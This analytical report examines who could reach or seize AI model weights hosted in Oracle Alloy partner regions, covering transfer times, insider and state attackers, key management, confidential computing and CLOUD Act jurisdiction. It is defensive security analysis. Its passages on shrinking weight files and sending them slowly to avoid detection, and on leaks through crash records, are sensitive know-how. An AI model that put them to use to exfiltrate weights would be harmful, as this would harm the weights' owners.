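A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That is 1,120 gigabits, so one of the region's two 10 Gbit/s internet circuits could carry it in 112 seconds, or about two minutes. Sarashina is much larger, with 460 billion parameters according to SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*. At two bytes each that would be 920 gigabytes. (SoftBank has also developed a smaller Sarashina mini, so the version on sale may not be this large.)

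The table gives the minimum times for the circuits that Oracle requires, with no other traffic and no overhead.

| Circuit | Speed | 140 GB | 920 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One internet circuit | 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Emergency circuit to the edge routers | 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 2 hours |
| Internet access for on-site staff | 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 20 hours |

The slower circuits are less useful to a thief than these figures suggest, because neither connects directly to the servers that hold model files. Someone would first have to move the file to a machine that one of the circuits reaches.

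A thief could also shrink the file or send it slowly. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to shrink models with some loss of quality, reduces 140 gigabytes to 35. Sending the full 140 gigabytes over thirty days takes about 0.43 Mbit/s, less than a typical video call. Even the two-minute transfer at full speed might go unnoticed in a region where other customers routinely copy large databases.

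RAND expected the size of frontier models to help defenders, because transfers of terabytes are easier to detect and block. For its stronger levels of protection, it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Some of the experts it interviewed thought such limits very useful and cheap to apply, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. In Alloy, the limit would have to apply to the machines that hold the weights, since a cap on the whole region would slow every customer's traffic.

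### One weight file from upload to deletion

Suppose the bank has tuned a 70-billion-parameter open model in its own offices and wants to run it through Model Import. The bank uses the default encryption and has bought no special protection for keys or hardware.

To upload the weights, the bank's engineer sends the file to its object storage in the region over an encrypted connection. Someone tapping the cable in the data centre would see only encrypted data. Oracle's storage software must decrypt the file when it arrives, so it handles the readable file before encrypting it again for the disk. The operator's staff are not involved unless the bank has given them permissions in its tenancy as part of a managed service.

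Default encryption protects a weights file on a stolen disk, but the storage service can still decrypt the file whenever it receives an authorised request. An engineer who controls the service may be able to make it do so, and wouldn't need physical access to the disk.

Loading an imported model copies its weights from storage to the cluster, creating at least one more copy. The processors can't calculate with weights encrypted for storage, so ordinary disk encryption doesn't protect the loaded copy. The bank probably can't log in to these machines, since it sends requests for an imported model to an address that Oracle's service manages. Oracle also determines the hardware. Its *Generative AI Dedicated Cluster Shapes by Region* lists the cluster configuration needed for each model that Oracle hosts itself.

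While the model is serving requests, its weights stay in graphics memory, perhaps for months, which gives an engineer with privileged access to the cluster the longest opportunity to reach them. People without such access could try two attacks that RAND lists: model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs the weights from the model's answers, and distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model to imitate those answers. The bank's own staff could attempt either, as could its customers if the bank lets them use the model. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that nobody knew how feasible these attacks on AI systems were.

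**Backup and crash records.** If the bank keeps a spare copy of the weights in another region, that copy needs the same protection as the original. Crash records are harder for the bank to control. When a program fails, the system can save the contents of its memory, which may include weights, so that engineers can find the cause. Oracle's announcement of the service doesn't address whether it makes such records or removes model data from them. If it does make them, the people who diagnose faults would normally read them. A full copy of the weights is unlikely to leave through the security tickets that Oracle describes for Dedicated Region, since it would need 14,000 attachments. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways to steal a model, and warns that one such copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence.

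The bank can delete the weights file from its storage and shut down the cluster. It has to rely on Oracle's assurance that the copies it never saw are gone too, including temporary files and any crash records. Deletion also doesn't affect any copy that someone has already taken.

In the table, "documented" means Oracle has published the answer for Alloy or for its cloud services generally. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how such systems work or from Oracle's documents on Dedicated Region. "Possibly" means some of the people in that column could technically read the weights, even if the rules forbid it.

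| Stage | Bank's authorised staff | Operator's administrators | Data-centre staff | Oracle's engineers | Oracle's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Yes (documented) | Unknown | No (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Storage | Yes (documented) | Unknown | No (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Loading into graphics memory | Probably not (inferred) | Unknown | Very unlikely (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | Yes (documented) |
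| Serving | Probably not (inferred) | Unknown | Very unlikely (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | Yes (documented) |
| Bank's own backup | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | No (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Crash record, if one exists | Unknown | Unknown | No (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| After deletion | No (inferred) | Unknown | No (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |

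Every entry in the column for the operator's administrators is "unknown" because Oracle hasn't said clearly whether partners' staff can log in to the machines. "Possibly" would be a better answer for a region where the partner manages the hardware. The answers for Oracle's engineers are inferences because Oracle hasn't stated publicly that an engineer could open a customer's model.

Who has the weights at the start depends on how the model is supplied. With an Oracle-managed model, Oracle has them from the start and the bank never receives them. With Sarashina, SoftBank's side has the original file and the end customer only sends prompts. On a rented GPU server, the bank's engineers control the operating system and can read the weights in memory.

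Buying the processors changes little in the table. Under Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Customer Owned GPU*, the customer owns the graphics processors and prepares the data centre, while Oracle installs, monitors and maintains the equipment and manages the AI platform. The offer suits a buyer whose regulator or procurement rules require it to own the hardware. Oracle promotes it as a way to keep weights within a jurisdiction, which it may well do, but Oracle's staff still administer the machines.

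### Which insiders and attackers RAND considered

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, lists 38 methods attackers could use to steal model weights. The methods fall into nine categories and range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The report also sorts attackers into five levels of capability and describes the security needed against each.

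| RAND level | Attackers | A comparable case in Alloy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Someone trying stolen passwords at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Someone exploiting a late patch |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An employee of the bank, the operator or Oracle |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | A foreign agency working through a supplier |
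| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | The same agency with far more money and time |

The right-hand column applies RAND's levels to Alloy, which RAND didn't examine. RAND did consider models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, and a developer whose weights are in a partner's data centre is in a similar position.

RAND's second level isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks there. A bank worried about a dishonest administrator therefore needs the third level, at which few people may access the weights, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and software lets authorised staff use the model without copying it. Some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. An Alloy customer can't easily take part in that argument,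 because it doesn't know how many people at the operator and at Oracle could reach its cluster.

Oracle's documented login rules for Dedicated Region include two of RAND's second-level measures, physical security keys and logs of sensitive actions. A dishonest engineer with a valid reason to log in would pass them. Protection against such an engineer depends more on what the machine allows after login, which Oracle's public documents cover much less well.

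RAND also counts vendors with access to information as a route for attackers. The operator is the bank's vendor and Oracle is the operator's vendor, so a foreign agency that wanted the fraud model could look for a weak point at any of the three companies. Data-centre staff have fewer options, but they could still do damage. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Such a cable could be more useful than a stolen disk if someone plugged it into an administrator's laptop.

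Keeping weights in a country offers less protection from that country's own government than from foreign ones. RAND's estimates mostly concern foreign states, and it warns that theft is much harder to prevent where intelligence services have a history of targeting domestic organisations. If a company in such a country is most worried about its own government, hosting weights in a local region may make them easier for that government to reach.

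In 2024, RAND did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against the most capable attackers with standard products and methods. An Alloy region has to be connected to the internet, so by that assessment it is no safer than any public cloud for weights that a leading state badly wants, and neither is a safe place for them.

RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the framework to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 methods of attack. A customer that trains a model in an Alloy region exposes this know-how along with the weights. An engineer could learn a training method from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so it lacks the modest protection that 140 gigabytes of weights get from their size. RAND contrasts such insights with weights, which a company can gather in one place and guard. Hosting a closed model with several cloud partners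 reduces that advantage, because each region adds a place to guard.

### "The partner operates the region, so Oracle cannot reach the weights"

Partners' press releases and Oracle's brochures invite this conclusion without quite stating it. It depends on three premises:

1. The partner operates the region.
2. Whoever operates a region controls all privileged access to its machines.
3. Nobody can reach the weights without privileged access.

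The first premise is true of the business and seems to be true of the building. The evidence about the machines is conflicting, but most of the technical documentation, including Oracle's Alloy overview, suggests the premise is false for them.

Having the partner's staff do all the routine work on the machines doesn't rule out access by Oracle, which keeps its own route into the region.

Oracle could also copy weights without anyone logging in, by changing the software that loads them, which it writes and updates. No public evidence suggests that Oracle has done this, and it would be ruinous for the company if a partner found out. For the models that Oracle itself supplies, it had the weights before they reached the region.

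Oracle's contracts, staff rules and reputation are good reasons to expect that it won't take a customer's weights, but they don't show that it can't. A customer whose regulator asks about technical access needs to know whether Oracle could take them. The customer could argue that Oracle can't in a region where the partner approved every Oracle login, controlled the keys, and could inspect each update before installing it, but Oracle's public documents don't describe Alloy that way.

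### "Oracle administers the platform, so Oracle holds custody"

Critics of foreign cloud companies may be tempted by the opposite argument, which also has three premises:

1. Oracle administers the platform.
2. An administrator of the platform can read the weights on it.
3. Whoever can read the weights has custody of them.

The evidence for the first premise is good, except perhaps for the hardware, which some partners may manage themselves.

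Whether an administrator can read the weights depends on the job. An engineer who manages the region's switches or maintains its identity service may have no way to log in to the AI cluster. Someone who can log in with full rights to the machine running the model, or who can change its software, may well be able to read them. Oracle very probably employs people with this access for its managed AI service, because customers pay it to run that service. Some of Oracle's engineers could therefore probably read the weights, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, and a customer's choice of keys or hardware protection could weaken even this one.

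Being able to read the weights would not give Oracle custody of them. Custody includes the ability to stop others from copying or releasing the weights, and Oracle doesn't have that ability. The bank still has the original file in its offices and could publish it on Hugging Face at any time. Oracle couldn't prevent that or recover the model afterwards.

The bank also has incomplete custody. It can read, copy, release and delete its file, but it can't stop an Oracle engineer who has the necessary access, and it may be unable to stop one of the operator's engineers. Google keeps Gemini's weights and decides who may use them, so an Alloy customer would have no custody of them. Custody hardly matters for an unmodified copy of Llama, because nobody can stop anyone else from having one.

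## Encryption keys, access approval and confidential computing

An Alloy customer can't choose who administers the machines beneath its tenancy, but it may be able to make the administrators' access less useful for obtaining its model weights. It can keep its encryption keys where the administrators can't reach them, or run the model on processors that encrypt their own memory. In some Oracle products, customers can also approve each login by Oracle's staff. For Alloy, Oracle clearly documents only the encryption key options.

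### Two keys for one file

A cloud service usually encrypts a stored file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. The storage service keeps the encrypted data key beside the file. To open the file, it sends the encrypted data key to a separate key service, which decrypts it with the master key and returns it. The storage service then decrypts the file on its own machines.

Oracle's cloud uses this method, called envelope encryption, according to Oracle's *Key Management FAQ*. It is much faster than sending whole files to the key service, which accepts at most 4 kilobytes per request. Encrypting a 140-gigabyte model that way would take about 35 million requests.

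The holder of the master key can refuse to unlock the data key but cannot control the weights once the storage service has decrypted them for use.

### Where Oracle keeps the master key

Oracle's key service, Vault, can hold master keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that create and use keys internally. In a paper on data sovereignty, Oracle (2024) says its modules meet a US government standard and erase their keys if they detect tampering. A technician who stole a module should therefore be unable to recover its keys.

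Vault also offers software keys, which it stores on a server and lets customers export. In the public cloud these are free, while hardware-protected keys cost money after the first 20 versions. A bank with valuable weights should check which kind of key it is using.

In the same paper, Oracle says that Vault stays entirely inside the realm and that all its deployment models, including Alloy, have Vault and the hardware modules. A key normally stays in the region where the customer created it. The bank's master key would then be in the operator's data centre, perhaps near the weights it protects.

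Oracle administers the modules in its public cloud but hasn't specified whether an Alloy operator can do so instead. This matters less because a hardware-protected key can't leave its module, so an administrator shouldn't be able to copy it. The storage service is still the easier route to the data, because it has the bank's permission to use the key.

| Option | Who runs the key hardware | Works with Oracle's storage services | Availability in Alloy |
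|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Oracle | Yes | Yes, as in all deployment models |
| Dedicated KMS | Oracle installs patches; the customer controls its section and that section's administrators | No | Not stated |
| External KMS | The customer | Yes | Yes, Oracle names Alloy |

Dedicated KMS (key management service) gives the customer its own section of a module, which the customer's applications use directly. Since Oracle's storage services can't use these keys, the bank would have to encrypt the weights itself before storing them. This is more work, but the storage service would never handle a readable copy.

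A Vault customer can also create a key outside Vault and import a copy. The customer then controls how the key is generated, but can't block its use by withholding the original, because the imported copy works without it.

### Keys outside the region

External KMS lets the customer stop Oracle services from unlocking its data keys. The customer keeps its master keys in a system made by Thales, a European security company, and can host that system anywhere. Vault holds only a reference to each master key. To unlock a data key, an Oracle service must send a request to the Thales system, and the request fails if the customer has blocked the master key. Oracle says in *How External KMS Works* that this works the same way in Alloy as in its public cloud.

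Oracle gives the outside key system 500 milliseconds to connect and one second to reply, and returns an error if a retry also fails. If the bank's link to that system goes down, any server that restarts during the outage may be unable to load the model.

The Thales system can confirm that a request came from the platform with the bank's authorisation, but it probably can't tell whether a bank employee or an engineer inside the platform caused it. Before unlocking anything, the system checks the request's digital token with Oracle's identity service, which in an Alloy region is part of the platform whose administrators the bank is trying to guard against.

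Oracle lists its storage services, databases and Kubernetes service, which runs packaged applications, as compatible with external keys, but it doesn't list its generative AI service. A bank that uses Model Import could protect the original model file with an external key, but it should ask which key protects the copy on the AI cluster's disks.

### The customer, the operator or the developer as key holder

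If the bank holds the external key, it can block future decryption without entering the partner's building. It can't remove weights that are already in graphics memory, so the model would probably keep running until the server next had to load it.

If the operator holds the key, Oracle's software needs the operator's permission to decrypt the bank's data. SoftBank's cloud, which combines Oracle's key service with one of SoftBank's own, might offer a similar arrangement. The bank gains some protection against Oracle but depends on the operator for both the key and the building. If the operator's staff also have privileged access to the servers, this arrangement may be worse than leaving the key in Vault.

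The developer of a closed model has different reasons to hold the key. It may not trust the operator, Oracle or the end customer with the weights, and it may want to be able to end the licence by refusing to unlock them. But once it unlocks them on an ordinary server, anyone with full control of that server may be able to copy them.

Oracle warns that rotating a key doesn't re-encrypt existing files, so replacing the master key isn't enough if someone has already obtained a key. It advises customers who suspect a compromise to re-encrypt everything and disable the old key. Deleting a key from Vault takes at least seven days, but disabling one doesn't require that wait.

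### Approving a login by Oracle's staff

Operator Access Control lets a customer decide when Oracle's engineers may log in to certain machines. By default, these machines have no login accounts for Oracle's staff and refuse remote connections from them, according to Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026).

When Oracle's monitoring finds a problem, an engineer asks the customer for access and specifies the privileges needed. The customer can approve, reject or schedule the request. If the customer approves, the access-approval tool creates a temporary account for that engineer. It logs every command and keystroke, usually within 30 seconds, and the customer can read the log. The customer can revoke access at any time, which cuts the connection, stops the engineer's programs and deletes the account. If the work outlasts the engineer's shift, a colleague gets a separate account and the customer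 gets a notice.

The engineer's privileges depend on the type of access:

- Diagnostic access lets the engineer read system logs and run checks. Oracle says it doesn't expose customer data.
- Maintenance access adds restarts and configuration changes, which could interrupt the service.
- Hypervisor access lets the engineer reach the disks of customers' virtual machines, and Oracle warns that it poses significant risks to data.
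- Full access gives the engineer control of everything outside the customer's virtual machines, including the ability to stop the export of audit logs.

(Another type applies only to the servers that link Exadata equipment in a customer's building to Oracle's cloud.) To address the last problem, Oracle also logs the session on its own gateway servers, but the customer would then depend on Oracle's record of what Oracle's engineer did.

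Oracle tells customers to expect requests for full access when the fault involves drivers or hardware. AI servers rely heavily on both, so if Oracle extended the tool to them, many requests would probably be for full access, the most intrusive type.

Oracle asks customers to approve or reject access requests within 15 minutes. If a customer takes longer, Oracle might not count a disruption against its availability commitment. Customers can approve some or all types of access in advance. They keep the logs and can still revoke access, but an engineer with prior approval can reach the machine before anyone at the customer has read the request.

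### Whether Alloy has an equivalent

Oracle lists Operator Access Control as supporting Exadata database machines, both in customers' buildings and as a dedicated service in public clouds; Compute Cloud@Customer, a smaller installation of Oracle servers in a customer's building; and Autonomous Database on dedicated Exadata equipment. The list doesn't include Alloy, Dedicated Region or the machines behind the generative AI service.

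Alloy offers many of the same services as the public cloud, so an Alloy customer that rents a dedicated Exadata database might be able to use the tool for that database. The tool wouldn't protect a model running elsewhere in the region.

Oracle's security documentation for Dedicated Region describes time limits and logging for staff logins, but no step in which the customer approves a login. No public Oracle document describes such a step for GPU servers in Alloy either. A partner could have negotiated one privately, and a customer can reasonably ask for evidence of it.

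If Oracle extended the tool to Alloy, the operator would probably receive the approval requests, because the operator is Oracle's customer. That would apply even if the engineer wanted to log in to a server running the bank's model. On a server shared by several end customers, no single customer could sensibly have a veto over repairs that affect the others. Giving the end customer a veto would be easier on an AI cluster that belongs to one tenancy.

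The tool also covers only people who type commands. Oracle excludes its automated tools, so even if a customer rejected every login, Oracle's automation could still install software, including changes to the program that loads the weights.

### What a customer's logs record

Oracle's cloud includes an Audit service that gives each customer a record of requests to the cloud's public programming interface, such as actions in the web console and commands from the customer's own tools. According to Oracle, an entry shows who made the request, what they did, when, and from which network address.

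The bank could use this record to find out that an employee had disabled a key or changed a permission. It would also see changes that the operator's support staff made through the interface, if the bank had given them accounts in its tenancy.

An Oracle engineer who logs in to a server through a gateway doesn't use the public interface, so the Audit service as described wouldn't record the session, and the bank would have to rely on Oracle's own logs. The Audit service also wouldn't record someone reading the server's memory.

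The key records have a similar gap. Oracle says in its FAQ that Audit shows management actions, such as creating, rotating and disabling keys, but doesn't make clear whether it also shows every use of a key to open a file. Oracle's *Protecting Sensitive Healthcare Workloads with Confidential Computing on OCI* gives an example for hospitals in which a separate logging service records access to keys. Even a complete record might show only that the storage service made a valid request.

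A bank with an external key system can keep its own record of key requests and compare the two. A key request at 3 a.m. on a night when none of the bank's servers restarted would be worth investigating. The comparison works better for a weights file than for a database in constant use, because the bank rarely opens the weights file.

### Processors that hide their memory

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who reads that memory from outside the virtual machine sees scrambled data. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

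Encryption alone doesn't tell a remote developer whether the protection is on, because an administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was a protected one. Attestation lets the developer check, using a signed report from the processor that identifies its firmware, its settings and the software that started in the protected area. The report identifies the software by a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.

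Oracle describes three roles in this process. The attester is the protected machine that presents the report. The verifier checks the report's signature and contents against a policy. The relying party, such as a hospital with patient data, uses the result to decide whether to release a key. It can also run the verifier itself.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the approved software writes the weights to an unencrypted disk, the attestation report will still be valid, but the weights will leak.

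### Which protected processors Oracle offers

*Confidential Computing*, in Oracle's cloud documentation, lists the supported machines and their locations. The only processors it lists are AMD's.

| Machine type | Protection | Customer can verify it by attestation | Where Oracle offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AMD virtual machines (E3 and E4) | Memory encryption | No | Nine public regions |
| Newer AMD virtual machines (E5 and E6) | Memory encryption and protection against tampering | Yes | Public regions, with three exceptions for E5 |
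| Older AMD whole servers | The customer can build protected virtual machines | No | Public regions |
| Newer AMD whole servers | The same, with protection against tampering | Yes | Public regions or all realms, since Oracle's accounts conflict |
| Graphics servers | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Oracle's documentation and one of its blog posts conflict on whether Alloy can have whole servers with confidential computing. In the documentation, Oracle limits them to the public realm. In the post, which covers the same processors, Oracle says the newer whole servers have the feature "in all realms and regions". If the post is right, an Alloy customer could rent one, provided the operator had installed it. In both sources, Oracle limits the ready-made protected virtual machines to public regions.

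If the bank rented a whole server, it would have to build the virtual machines on it and run its own attestation service. Oracle warns that turning on confidential mode for such a server doesn't by itself give those virtual machines their own protection or attestation. The bank would also have to give up Shielded Instances, another Oracle security option, because customers can't combine it with confidential computing.

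A small fraud-detection model could run on such a server without graphics processors. A 70-billion-parameter language model would probably be too slow without them, but the protection doesn't cover an ordinary graphics processor's memory. Oracle explains in a post about its Linux operating system that others can read that memory without restriction, even when the processor is attached to a protected virtual machine.

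NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors have a confidential mode that closes this gap by encrypting traffic between the processor and the protected virtual machine and blocking direct access to graphics memory. Oracle has announced that Hopper processors are available for Alloy and that it is taking orders for Blackwell ones. An Alloy region may therefore already have capable hardware, but someone has to enable the mode on the host server, along with matching protection in its main processor. In Oracle's managed AI service, that would be whoever administers the cluster.

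Oracle's engineers have run the combination on Intel processors and Blackwell GPUs, but with development software that Oracle told customers not to use in production. Intel's protection has since reached a regular release of Oracle's Linux kernel. Oracle's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* still classes it as a technical preview outside Oracle's cloud, which suggests Oracle supports it more fully inside. This support could lead to a cloud service with protected GPUs, but Oracle hasn't listed one for Alloy.

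### What physical access changes

AMD and Intel both exclude sophisticated physical attacks on a running server from the threats these protections are meant to stop, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) explains. Customers therefore have to trust the facility that houses the server.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to protected machines extracted secrets from them using two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit a weakness in how current processors encrypt memory, and fixing it would require hardware changes. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail worked against the latest protections from Intel and AMD and also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors. A developer might therefore receive a convincing attestation report from a machine that wasn't protecting the model.

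Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks were outside the scope of their products. This matches what they had promised, but it does little for a customer whose main worry is the company that owns the building.

An attacker still needs specialised equipment and time with a running machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, distinguishes this from a technician handling switched-off hardware, against whom the protection is meant to hold. It also notes that in ordinary clouds one company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor, which leaves the customer in the odd position of distrusting that company's administrators while having to trust its data-centre staff.

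Alloy could separate those roles, with Oracle's remote engineers probably administering the hypervisor and the partner guarding the building. Confidential computing would suit Alloy rather well for a customer worried mainly about Oracle's engineers, since they couldn't touch the servers. The partner's staff would be the greater concern, particularly if the partner manages the hardware.

The separation may be less clear in practice. If Oracle's technicians work inside a cage in Alloy regions, as they do in Dedicated Regions, Oracle has people with physical access as well as people with remote access, and whether the partner can reach a server depends on who controls the cage. The operator's cameras would help detect tampering, but the operator would also hold the recordings.

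Some researchers have proposed extending attestation to cover a machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes matching the processor's report with a certificate from the cloud provider to show that the machine belongs to that provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* likewise proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. This would stop an outsider from passing off a server in a private workshop as one in a guarded data centre. In Alloy, it would show the developer that the machine was in the partner's building, which doesn't help if the partner is the attacker.

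### A developer that releases its key only to an attested machine

Suppose a developer wants its closed, 70-billion-parameter model offered by a telecoms company from an Alloy region, but doesn't want the telecoms company or Oracle to have a copy. The example assumes the region has servers with protected CPUs and GPUs, which Oracle's public documents don't confirm for any Alloy region.

1. The developer encrypts the weights in its own offices and uploads only the encrypted file. It keeps the data key in a security module at home.
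2. It prepares a virtual machine with its own program for running the model, and records the measurement that an unaltered copy should produce.
3. The telecoms company starts this virtual machine on a protected server. The machine creates a private key inside its encrypted memory and a matching public key, which others can use to send it secrets.
4. The machine sends the developer signed reports from the main and graphics processors, with its public key tied to them.
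5. The developer's verifier checks the signatures, the firmware versions, the measurement and whether the reports are recent.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the data key so that only this machine can open it, and sends it. The machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection.

In Oracle's hospital example, the verifier and the decryption keys are both in Oracle's cloud, with the keys in Vault. A developer that doesn't trust the region's administrators has good reason to keep both on its own infrastructure.

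This arrangement would keep several people from reaching the weights who otherwise could. Oracle's storage service would hold only an encrypted file. An Oracle engineer with control of the hypervisor could stop the virtual machine but couldn't read its memory if the chips worked as intended. The same would be true of the telecoms company's remote administrators.

The developer would still have to trust that AMD and NVIDIA designed their chips properly and protected the keys that sign the reports. It would also have to trust that its own program and the operating system around it don't write the weights to a log or crash record. Oracle supplies some of the software that starts a virtual machine in its cloud, so the developer would need to know which version to expect and have some reason to believe it was sound.

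It would also have to trust everyone who could reach the running server with the right equipment and enough time. That could include the telecoms company's technicians, Oracle's technicians, or an intruder. After TEE.fail, a valid attestation report is weaker evidence that the weights are protected from these people than that they are protected from a remote administrator.

If the developer used Oracle's Bring Your Own LLM service, Oracle's software would serve the model and would need the weights in readable form. Even if that software ran in a protected machine, the developer would be trusting it with the weights, unless the developer could inspect it and approve each new version.

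If the telecoms company replaced a graphics driver inside the virtual machine, the measurement would change and the developer's verifier would reject the machine. The model could not restart until the developer had tested and approved the new version. During an urgent security fix, slow approval could leave the telecoms company's customers without service.

The developer could end the arrangement by refusing the key at the next restart. The machine already running would still have the weights, so the developer would need either to have written its program to shut down when permission expired or to ask the telecoms company to switch the machine off.

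## Contracts, courts and export rules

To get a copy of a model's weights, a court needs someone it can order to hand them over, and that may not be the person who can log in to the server. Legal control is the right, under a contract or through ownership of a company, to obtain data or decide what happens to it. A parent company may be entitled to see a subsidiary's accounts even if nobody at head office can log in to the subsidiary's computers. Technical access is the ability to open the data. An Oracle engineer may be able to copy a model that Oracle's contracts forbid the engineer to open. US courts consider both, so if it is unclear who runs the machines in an Alloy region, it is also unclear which governments can obtain the weights there.

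### The CLOUD Act's test

The main US law on data stored abroad, the CLOUD Act of March 2018, requires cloud and communications providers to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether or not the data is in the United States.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over a drug suspect's emails from a server in Ireland. An appeals court had sided with Microsoft in 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) describes that ruling as the exception and the Act as a return to the established rule, under which a company subject to US jurisdiction must produce the data it controls wherever it keeps it.

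*Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) largely agrees, and traces the rule to cases from the 1980s. In one, a grand jury investigating drug trafficking ordered the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, to produce records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The courts held the bank in contempt despite its argument that foreign secrecy laws forbade this. In another, a grand jury obtained the foreign documents of Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company, by serving an order on its New York subsidiary. The court reasoned that control of the documents mattered, regardless of their location.

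Both cases concerned a company's own records. In an Alloy region, the weights may belong to a bank and be stored in the building of a telecoms company that Oracle doesn't own. Oracle's only connection to them is its contract with the telecoms company and its remote access to the machines. The old cases don't show whether that is enough.

The Act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control" either. Hemmings and colleagues distinguish legal control from day-to-day control and treat each as a matter of degree. On their reading of the case law, a company with complete control of either kind would most likely have to produce the data, and a company with neither would not. Oracle usually wouldn't be a party to the case, and courts tend to demand less of non-parties because they have no interest of their own in hiding evidence.

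US courts apply the test differently, according to Global Data Review (2019), but either a legal right to the data or a practical ability to get it can be enough. The American law firm Skadden (2019) considered a situation fairly close to Alloy, in which another company in Germany holds a US provider's data. The firm expected courts to look at whether the US provider can reach the data in unencrypted form, does so in the ordinary course of business, and has close corporate and financial ties to the other company.

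### Whether Oracle is the provider

Suppose US prosecutors suspect that a Japanese start-up stole an American developer's model and is running it in a telecoms company's Alloy region near Tokyo. They want a copy of the weights to compare with the original. Oracle is the easiest company to serve with an order because it is American.

The prosecutors would need a warrant for the file. A judge would have to find probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a specific crime, and the warrant would have to describe the data, so it couldn't cover everything in the region. While the prosecutors prepare the application, they can tell Oracle to preserve evidence in its possession for 90 days and renew that request for another 90.

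Oracle could argue that the start-up isn't its customer. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a warrant to a cloud provider covers material held on behalf of "a subscriber or customer" of that provider's service. The start-up signed up with the telecoms company and may never have dealt with Oracle. Prosecutors could reply that Oracle runs the computing service whatever name appears on the console, and that the telecoms company is Oracle's customer. Congress wrote the underlying law in 1986, long before companies sold each other's clouds under their own names, and its wording doesn't make clear which argument is right.

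The weights seem to fit the statute. It covers files that a customer sends to the service electronically for storage or processing, which describes an uploaded model. It also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of such files, which could include a model that the start-up tuned inside the region on its own data. This argument isn't needed for models that Oracle supplies itself.

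Even if Oracle won on this point, prosecutors could try a grand jury subpoena, as they did with the Bank of Nova Scotia. The court would again have to decide whether Oracle controls the file.

### Whether Oracle has control

Prosecutors seeking weights from Oracle would start with its access to the machines. Oracle's engineers probably administer the platform, and those who run the managed AI service can very likely reach the weights on it. In its 2024 paper on data sovereignty, Oracle says that a global team operates and supports its "commercial public and dedicated cloud regions", and the paper also lists Alloy as a dedicated cloud. The same list includes Isolated Region, which has its own local staff, so the statement may not cover every product on the list. A court that treats the practical ability to obtain data as control could find that Oracle controls the weights. According to *Whose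 Law Governs Canadian Data?*, US courts have long taken this approach, under which control doesn't depend on which company nominally holds the data.

Oracle's best argument is that it doesn't control data it could reach only by breaking a contract. The Department of Justice itself cites an official commentary on the Convention on Cybercrime, the main international treaty on electronic evidence, under which a person controls data held elsewhere if they can "freely control production" of it. An engineer who would have to breach Oracle's agreement with the telecoms company, and perhaps Japanese law, is not free in that sense. Oracle also says it generally has no insight into what customers store, which would help it show that it doesn't open their files in the ordinary course of business. A partner such as Fujitsu is also an independent company, though the long contracts and licence payments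 tie it to Oracle financially.

Oracle's *Sovereign Cloud* page describes Alloy as a cloud that partners brand and operate, which would help its case. But in a blog post about the same products, Oracle says that "sovereign teams" operate the Alloy regions in Italy and Japan, and the same post mentions Oracle's own sovereign operations team in Japan. A prosecutor would ask who employs the teams in the Alloy regions. If Oracle's Japanese subsidiary did, the court would have to decide whether the American parent controls what the subsidiary can reach, which the Department of Justice calls a "fact-dependent inquiry".

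Whether a US court would find that Oracle has control of customers' files probably depends most on the contract and on who runs the machines that hold them. A court could well find control if Oracle's staff administer the AI cluster and the contract lets them retrieve the files. Oracle's argument is much stronger if the partner manages the servers and every Oracle login needs the partner's approval. Between these cases, the result may depend on whether the court requires a legal right to the data or accepts the practical ability to obtain it.

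The start-up could weaken the prosecutors' case by encrypting the file before uploading it and keeping the key. Skadden recommends this in *Understanding the CLOUD Act's Expansive Reach* (2018), and the Department of Justice says the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. A key in Oracle's Vault would help less, since Oracle's storage service can use it. But the start-up would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and it is unclear whether a court could order Oracle to copy them from a running server.

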